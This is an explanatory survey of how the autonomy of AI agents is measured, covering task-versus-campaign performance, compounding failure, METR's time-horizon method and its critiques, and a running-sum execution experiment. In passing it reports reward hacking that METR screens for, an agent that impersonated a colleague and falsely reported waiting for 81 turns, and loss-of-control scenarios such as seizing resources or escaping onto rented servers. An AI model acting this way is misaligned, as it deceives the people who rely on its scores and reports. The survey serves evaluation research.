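# Campaign-level planning and task-level skill in measuring the autonomy of AI agents

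## Tasks, campaigns and what it means for one to predict the other

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through software tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, to reach a goal that a person has set. Researchers mostly measure agents on single tasks, such as repairing a program, finding a figure or completing a form. But much of what people hope or fear agents will do takes longer, such as running a business, carrying a research project from idea to result or breaking into a well-defended network. These undertakings require the agent to choose its own intermediate goals and deal with the results of its earlier choices. An agent can be good at single tasks and still fail at a long undertaking. Researchers do not yet know whether a separate ability explains such failures, or whether scores on single tasks can predict performance on long undertakings.

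### The agent and the software around it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest way to turn one into an agent, which is to run it in a loop where it calls a tool, receives the result and makes the next call. The software that runs this loop is called the harness, or scaffold. It supplies the tools, prompts and memory, and determines what text the model receives. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds that it also schedules checks and recovery. For measurement, it is better to use "agent" to mean the model plus its harness, because every score comes from the pair, though some writers use the word for the model alone. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, repeatedly found that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness.

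A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When long work outgrows the window, the harness has to drop, store or compress the older text. Terminus-2, the harness that Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, replaces the older text with a summary of the work so far and some questions and answers about it. A large window is therefore not the same as an aptitude for long work. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that a harness that summarises heavily can carry a long task through a short window. A model with a very large window may also still start every session with no record of the last one.

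### A bug fix and a year of shopkeeping

A task consists of a desired end state and a way to check whether the agent has reached it. For example, an agent might be asked to fix a program that crashes when a user types a date in the wrong format. The agent finds the faulty line, changes it and runs the project's tests. The goal is clear, feedback arrives within minutes, and the fix doesn't depend on anything the agent did last month.

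The same agent could also be asked to run a small online shop and end the year with more money than it had at the start. It would have to find suppliers, choose stock, set prices, answer customers, pay bills and notice when a product stops selling. This is a campaign, a long undertaking with one overall aim and many dependent stages, which the agent must choose and revise for itself. A stage is a part of the campaign whose success someone can check separately, such as an order that arrives with the right goods at the agreed price. A component skill is the ability to complete one stage from a prepared starting point. To test the ordering skill, an evaluator might supply a budget, a list of suppliers and a list of goods, then check the resulting order. In an end-to-end run, the agent is given none of these, and if it overspent in February, it has less money for the March order.

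The prepared starting point makes component tests cheap and repeatable, but it also makes some decisions that the agent would otherwise have to make. Someone who writes the instruction "order these goods" has already decided that ordering is the right thing to do that week. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking the Residual* that revealing a stage's goal changes the information the agent has, so such a test differs from the campaign in more than its length.

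Researchers repeatedly name five abilities that a campaign demands beyond what its stages require: breaking a goal into parts, persisting, obtaining resources, carrying knowledge from one session to the next, and changing the plan. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) adds gathering information from noisy surroundings and coordinating many moving parts. "Strategic coherence", a convenient name for the core of these abilities, means keeping actions consistent with one aim over a long period and revising the plan when the evidence calls for it.

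Failures of these abilities look different from ordinary errors. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing size. On the larger tasks, the agents more often submitted a failed final answer with much of the work undone and tool calls still available. Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing with a plan that can no longer work. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner in a simulated software company. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

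*Work Agents* (2026) repeats a useful distinction between work within one context window, work that continues past it, and experience that accumulates from task to task. Fixing a bug usually requires only the first, while running a shop requires all three.

Forecasters care about campaigns because, as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) observes, the length of the tasks that agents can finish increasingly determines how much work people can delegate to them. They would like to infer campaign success from component scores because campaigns are expensive to run. An evaluator can repeat a ten-minute test hundreds of times but can afford to simulate only a few years of running a business, and nobody wants to stage a real escape of an AI system onto rented servers.

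The same problem is more acute for risk assessors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes autonomous planning and the earning or seizing of money and computing resources among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such scenarios would need several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. Tests of individual skills overstate the danger if agents are worse at combining skills than at using them one by one, but may understate it if agents recover well from their mistakes.

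### Five meanings of "long horizon"

Researchers use "long-horizon" to describe campaigns and many smaller tasks. Peng and colleagues distinguish five quantities the term can refer to: the minimum number of actions, the number of stages, the depth of the dependency chain, the running time, and the amount of earlier history in the model's input. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the time a human expert would need.

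Their main example compares two programming jobs. One is to rename a hundred unrelated items in a body of code. This job has a hundred stages, but no rename depends on any other, and a single command might perform them all. The other is to change how a system stores its data, which means altering the database's definition, then the code that reads and writes the data, then the interface through which other programs request it, and finally the program the customer uses. This job has only four stages, but each builds on the one before. Dependency depth, the number of stages on the longest such chain, is one for the renames and four for the storage change.

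Running time and length of history depend at least as much on the agent as on the task. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. On one set of terminal tasks that Huang and colleagues built, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ran for about 6 minutes per attempt and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash for about 40. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) excludes such differences by defining a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an optimal agent would need to complete it, so measuring it requires knowing the optimal route.

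Huang and colleagues tested how misleading the usual counts are. They told agents they had a limited number of turns, where a turn is one batch of commands followed by a look at the output, and recorded the smallest limit under which either of two models passed. Of the machine-generated tasks that their main model could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. In one dataset, whose creators reported an average of 16.3 turns, the median task needed only one, so the model could issue every command at once without reading any output. Tasks that no model passed gave no estimate, so the deepest ones may be missing. Human-curated tasks were harder for other models only when they involved both a lot of work and a lot of depth.

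Depth in this sense requires more than a chain of stages. If nothing unexpected happens, a script can carry out four dependent steps without checking the results along the way, and even the migration could take one turn. An agent has to stop and look when it cannot predict its environment, and a shop with real customers is very unpredictable.

### Why long tasks fail even when nothing new goes wrong

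Suppose an agent must make four independent repairs to a program and has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. This drop is called compounding, and it comes only from needing every stage to succeed, not from harder repairs or the agent losing track of its work. In general, if each of *n* independent stages succeeds with probability *p*, the whole succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

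| Success at each stage | 4 stages | 10 stages | 100 stages | Stages at which overall success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 11% | under 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | under 0.1% | 7 |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Small differences in an agent's success rate per stage become large over a hundred stages. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% per stage can complete about ten times as many stages with the same overall chance of success, without getting any better at planning. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to time. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, because doubling the length of any task squares the probability of success.

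So a low score on a long task does not by itself show that an agent can't plan. The evidence is stronger for an agent that Peng and colleagues imagine, which should complete the four repairs 41% of the time but does so only 10% of the time. They call the logarithm of the ratio between these two rates the horizon residual. Even then, the gap may have arisen because earlier edits damaged the code, the long record of past actions distracted the model, or the agent failed to recover from an early mistake. The comparison is also unfair if the stages in the long task were harder than the ones tested separately.

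The multiplication rests on three strong assumptions: every stage is necessary, the chances are independent, and a failure is final. Independence fails easily. If an agent always succeeds in four code bases out of five and never in the fifth, its average on single repairs is 80%. It will also complete four repairs in one randomly chosen code base 80% of the time, whereas multiplication predicts 41%. Peng and colleagues therefore want the prediction computed within each task before any averaging. The other two assumptions fail when the campaign is running a shop, because a good April can make up for a bad March and the result is a sum of money rather than a pass or a fail. The product is at best a crude benchmark for such campaigns.

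Segment pass rates taken from full runs can make compounding look better confirmed than it is. On the six-segment tasks of Huang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average segment with probability 0.88 and GLM-5.3-Flash with probability 0.74, and they completed all six segments in 47% and 16% of runs. Raising each average to the sixth power gives almost exactly these completion rates. This match is built in, because each segment's rate is the share of runs reaching it that go on to pass it. The figures therefore show how a small gap between models widens over a long task, but not whether scores from separate tests would have predicted the completion rates.

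### Two senses of "predict"

Component scores may rank agents correctly on a campaign without predicting how often each one succeeds, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose three agents succeed on single stages 80%, 90% and 95% of the time. Compounding these rates over four stages predicts campaign success rates of 41%, 66% and 81%. If the true rates are 5%, 10% and 20%, the ranking is correct but the forecasts are roughly four to eight times too high. Conversely, a forecast of 40% for each of ten similar agents may match their average success rate without indicating which agent will do best.

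A company choosing between two agents needs to know which will do better on campaigns, while a developer whose safety rules take effect once an agent can complete some dangerous campaign half the time needs to know the success rate itself. Rankings are much easier to predict correctly. Almost any two measures of ability will rise together across a sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones, so the real test is whether scores on component tasks can distinguish agents of similar overall strength.

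### Three rival views

On the compounding view, long tasks fail because they contain more opportunities for ordinary failure. In its simplest form, proposed by Ord, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need. By 2026 Ord had concluded instead that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish such a decline. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of work on half of all tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. Average success is then 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. The proportional loss shrinks with each added hour, which looks like a declining failure rate even though the rate is constant within every task. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models on an artificial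 task and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Under pure compounding, that accuracy would not change. But the largest part of the effect came from longer lists in the prompt, which has little to do with strategy.

The separate-ability view holds that agents lack an ability that tests of individual stages don't measure. Backlund and Petersson take up a conjecture by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the missing ability is long-term coherence. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu similarly argue that success depends on integrating individual capabilities into coherent behaviour. If they are right, agents with equal stage scores should differ on campaigns. A shortfall in one campaign would be weak evidence for this view, because many other things can cause it. If the ability is real, it should affect performance across campaigns, so an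 agent that runs a shop worse than its stage scores predict should also do worse than predicted at a long intrusion into a computer network.

The third possibility is that one general capability drives performance on both stages and campaigns. Stage scores would then predict how agents rank on campaigns well, though perhaps no better than scores on an unrelated mathematics exam would. This is compatible with compounding, which concerns how one agent's performance changes as tasks grow longer, whereas general capability concerns differences between agents. It conflicts with the separate-ability view, which is correct only if agents with the same stage scores and the same general capability still differ consistently in how well they perform on campaigns.

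## METR's time horizon: autonomy measured by task length

METR's time horizon measures an agent's ability by how long tasks take people. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The human time indicates how difficult a task is, not how long the agent can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A task that takes a person eight hours therefore counts as eight hours even if the agent finishes it in two.

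Longer tasks leave more room for planning and for mistakes. METR has tested the same agents on tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours, so its results may help show whether long tasks require something that short ones do not.

### From timed experts to a fitted curve

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their pay as $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time.

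METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half, so a slow attempt has less effect on the geometric mean. METR can't always get valid human times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 29% of the task lengths they re-analysed were values supplied by experts instead of measured times.

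METR then combines a model with a harness, fixes spurious failures on a small set of development tasks, and has the agent make six independent attempts at every task in the main set. Each attempt passes or fails. METR uses automated searches and human reviewers to find reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the intended work, and the reviewers rescore the runs where it occurred. They also check that the agent had a large enough token budget. The process usually takes one to two weeks.

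Next, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal (*h*/*t*)^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

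Suppose an agent attempts twelve tasks six times each. Four tasks take people 30 minutes, four take two hours and four take eight hours, which makes 24 runs at each length. The agent passes 18 of the 30-minute runs, 12 of the two-hour runs and 6 of the eight-hour runs. It passes half of the two-hour runs, so *h* is two hours. Each fourfold increase in length divides the odds of success by three, so 4^β = 3 and β is about 0.79. The 80% horizon is then 120 minutes × (1/4)^(1/0.79), or about 21 minutes.

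Real results never fall on the curve this neatly. As Alexander Barry of METR (2026) explains, METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

### From four minutes to more than sixteen hours

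METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It initially estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR had also noted a possible acceleration in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but had only six data points for it. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

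Agents soon began to outgrow the tasks, and in January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Of these, 31 had estimated lengths of eight hours or more, a range the best agents were about to reach. *Efficiency vs Capability* found that METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, so most of the lengths in this range were expert estimates.

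In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says she forecast in mid-January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is barely above the estimate for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, and the upper end is more than eight working days. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for those tasks were more often guesses than the times for shorter ones.

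In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The next month METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set an upper bound from capability tests alone.

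### The November 2026 update and its judgment tasks

METR published a larger revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). The new suite, TH2, includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones. The doubling time is now 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, about three times the annual growth METR first estimated.

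The update also covers work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

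Models have still improved on the first task. METR rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently get much better before a researcher would want to use it, so a count of useful designs would have shown no progress.

Training is one explanation for the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the merits of that choice may take years to become clear. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

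METR had seen a similar contrast within a single model. In the June tests, Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview on the hard software tasks and solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. But on the one open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and misjudged which information mattered. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used more tests that could reveal the same weakness, including Sunlight, in which the agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report, and a benchmark of conceptual argument. In November METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that claim to verifiable tasks.

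A campaign requires choosing the right measure of success, so these results give some reason to doubt that a long time horizon on software carries over to campaigns. They are weaker evidence for a separate ability that only long tasks reveal. Judging a philosophical argument is a short task, and a model that does it badly lacks a component skill that METR's older tests did not measure. If that is the main problem, a better set of short tests could still predict performance on campaigns.

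### A thousand short problems and one long task

METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that people cannot trivially split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Under this definition, combining short problems does not lengthen a time horizon.

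A long METR task therefore resembles a campaign in some ways. The agent has to break the work into parts, keep track of what it has learned and recover when a repair makes matters worse. It also has to work with the results of its earlier edits, so each attempt is an end-to-end run. But METR chooses the goal, prepares the computer and provides a clear test of success. The agent never has to find money or customers or decide whether the system is worth debugging, and nothing it does on one task affects the next.

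A single time horizon also combines everything that helps an agent finish a task. One agent may reach ten hours because it rarely makes mistakes, and another because it makes many and repairs them. They would get the same score, though the second might cope much better in a business with unreliable suppliers. METR could tell them apart only by also testing the parts of each task from prepared starting points.

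Critics have mostly objected to what people infer from the graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share it often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference too. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since an employee who already knows the project might need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that their performance dropped substantially when their output was scored holistically instead of with automatic tests.

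OpenAI has since reported a similar result. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models do less well on real tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret this, and the comparison can't settle it because the employees' tasks differ from METR's in difficulty as well as realism.

METR responds to the charge of narrowness mainly by citing similar exponential trends it found in other fields, though with very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The measure also depends on human time predicting AI success, which it doesn't do in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, where human time and AI success were weakly correlated, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human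 time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time predicts success poorly, an "eight-hour horizon" has little meaning, even if the success rates behind it are accurate.

### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord's half-life model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The agent then completes a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. Setting this probability to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should have an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes.

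METR's published ratios of 80% to 50% horizons are lower than Ord's model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-5 had horizons of 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18, and o3 had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Ord's model would have predicted 80% horizons of 44 and 30 minutes. The gap between the two horizons was wider still for Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours for 50% and little more than one hour for 80%.

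Some of this gap may come from METR's choice of curve. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the results were now strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. Other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.6, its ratio would be about 0.27. Errors in the human times probably lower the ratio further, so the published figures don't rule out Ord's model on their own.

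Repeated runs provide better evidence. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but it did not have an even chance on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third in all six runs, failed about a third in all six, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on each task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them. Across METR's whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same result for 83% of agent-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected from independent runs at the fitted success rates. Two tasks that take people the same amount of time can evidently differ enormously in difficulty for the same agent.

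A mix of easy and hard tasks lowers the ratio even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. The hard tasks lower its average success rate at short lengths, while the easy ones raise it at long lengths. The table compares this agent with one that has a single half-life of two hours and with the agent from the worked fit.

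| Human time for the task | Worked fit | One half-life of 2 hours | Half-lives of 30 minutes and 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 75% | 84% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 6% | 38% |
| *80% horizon* | *21 minutes* | *39 minutes* | *21 minutes* |

Two kinds of task can produce a ratio like GPT-5's, but the success rate at eight hours is then higher than in the worked fit. Zhao shows that a suitable mixture of constant failure rates can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5 and o3. The curve is also compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task.

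Measuring how often several runs of the same task all succeed can distinguish these possibilities. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in four runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a four-hour task. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found that this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, whereas Ord inferred in 2026 that it falls.

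The calculation assumes that the first half hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a task that takes half an hour in total, so it doesn't establish that agents lose track of what they are doing during long work. In Zhao's experiments on artificial tasks, early steps got harder when the model had to do more steps in total. The early parts of METR's longer tasks may also be harder, since a large project can be confusing from the start. Checking this would require results from the same checkpoint in shorter and longer versions of a task, but METR's data record only whether the agent passed at the end.

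The choice between these accounts hardly matters for ranking agents. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both exponential decay and METR's logistic curve to results on mathematical programming problems, and the two rankings of the models closely matched. The choice matters a lot for estimating horizons at high reliability. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 1.7 minutes under a single half-life, but only 22 seconds under the worked fit. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

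### Errors in the human yardstick

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, but people's times vary a lot. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose length METR has overestimated, so the errors inflate the horizons of the strongest agents rather than cancelling out. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the times and extrapolated back from the resulting horizons to zero noise. This made the 50% horizons of the best models about 30% lower, but he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

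Averaging only the successful attempts, as METR does, creates a bias in the opposite direction. A task that most people fail can look short because only the quickest finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed the data in late November and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The speed bonuses and help from AI also push recorded times down. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, METR allowed people to use AI on the machine learning research problems in its suite.

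The growth rate is much less sensitive to such errors. If every recorded time were half the true time, every horizon would also be half its true value, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

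An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. For example, ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, though the available data can't test this. If so, their speed would make the longest tasks look too short, and METR would have underestimated how fast horizons are growing.

Barry thinks the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these choices, often a factor of two in each direction. When he excluded the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the drop came from removing five problems in machine learning research, a type of work at which this model seems especially good.

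Even if human times were measured perfectly, an extra hour might not always add the same amount of difficulty. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They let difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as human time increases, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's graph.

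Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on unseen task families better than the standard method did on all twelve measures they used. Barry had earlier tried flexible curves without success, but he fitted a separate curve to each model, while Nguyen and Fithian fitted one that all the models share. Their correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide. They don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but they warn that difficulty could flatten out again beyond 30 hours, where they had no data. If it does, an agent's horizon could jump from a week to a month with little change in its ability.

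Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. This undermines the claim that ability itself is growing exponentially, but it doesn't invalidate forecasts in hours, such as when an agent will pass half of METR's 40-hour tasks.

Barry hid one family of tasks at a time and checked how well various curves predicted each agent's results on it. The best predictions came from giving every agent the same slope, β, so that a single number per agent, *h*, determines its expected success on both ten-minute and ten-hour tasks. Giving agents separate slopes made the predictions slightly worse. This is evidence against a separate ability for long work. If some agents had one, their success would fall more slowly as tasks lengthened, and separate slopes should have improved the predictions.

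This favours the view that one general ability underlies performance on both short and long tasks, at least for well-specified software tasks of up to 30 hours. The test could easily miss modest differences, because the suite has few long tasks and a handful of failures on trivial ones can change an agent's slope.

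## Following a supplied plan: the running-sum experiment

METR's tasks require an agent to work out what to do and then do it, so a failure on a long task could come from a bad plan or from a slip in carrying out a good one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the need to plan. They gave language models every fact they needed, told them what to do at each step, and measured how long the models kept going without a mistake. They call this ability execution.

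### A dictionary and a running total

The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word and must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. For example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total after both is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total falls to −39. The sequence of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires.

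Sinha and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. If a model reports 58 instead of 57 after "coach" and makes no further mistakes, the run counts as failed from then on, but every later turn counts as correct.

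They tested four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs with one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, so its average chance of getting through each of those turns was at most about 95.5%. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the task needs no extra knowledge and their first-turn scores were nearly the same.

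When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, the models made almost no errors on either, even over many turns. Accuracy declined slowly when the models only had to keep a running total of supplied numbers, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. A forecast of run length based on the separate lookup and addition scores would have been far too high, even though the task requires no strategy.

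### From step accuracy to run length

Under simple compounding, a model with constant accuracy *p* per step completes *H* steps with probability *p*ᴴ. To find the length at which its chance of success has fallen to some threshold *s*, set *p*ᴴ = *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *H* × log(*p*) = log(*s*), so

*H* = log(*s*) / log(*p*)

At a 50% threshold, 99% per-step accuracy again gives about 69 steps (−0.6931 / −0.01005), and 99.9% gives about 693 (−0.6931 / −0.0010005). Raising the threshold to 80% reduces both lengths by the same factor, to about 22 and 223 steps.

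For values of *p* close to 1, log(*p*) is roughly −(1 − *p*), so the 50% run length is about 0.69 divided by the failure rate. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the run length, and the same gain in accuracy adds many more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 90.9% adds less than one step, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 624.

The "illusion" in the title is that progress seems to slow down while the length of run a model can complete keeps growing. A model needs 98.92% accuracy per step for a run of 64 steps, 99.46% for 128 and 99.73% for 256. On a test of single steps, each improvement is about half as large as the one before, even though the run length doubles each time. Sinha and colleagues point out that METR's exponential trend is compatible with shrinking gains per step. The formula shows only that this could happen, because METR's tasks do not consist of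 equal, independent steps.

The formula also shows that high component scores make run length hard to forecast. An evaluator who tests 1,000 single steps and sees one failure has measured an accuracy of 99.9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.4% to 99.997%. That range corresponds to run lengths between about 124 and 27,000 steps. A useful forecast would require a far larger component test, even if every assumption behind the formula were true.

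### How earlier mistakes cause later ones

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the assumption of constant accuracy was false. Under the scoring rule, an inherited wrong total could not cause this drop by itself. Either the growing text or the models' own mistakes made the task harder.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Since the turn and the format stayed the same, any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors in the history. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

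Larger models coped better with long tasks but no better with earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the error rate in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train language models largely to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a history full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

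A correct history is the kind of prepared starting point that component tests use. If every test of a stage starts from a clean record, the results will overstate how well the same model performs after several hours of its own mistakes. Peng and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a history's content matters as well as its length. The experiment also illustrates one way a horizon residual could arise without a planning failure.

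However, the planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificial mistakes failed to teach models to correct themselves, and attributes the failure to such a mismatch. The effect in the running-sum task could therefore be larger or smaller than in natural runs.

### Reasoning before answering

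Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which developers call thinking. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or earlier turns may influence them less because the harness deletes their old reasoning. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

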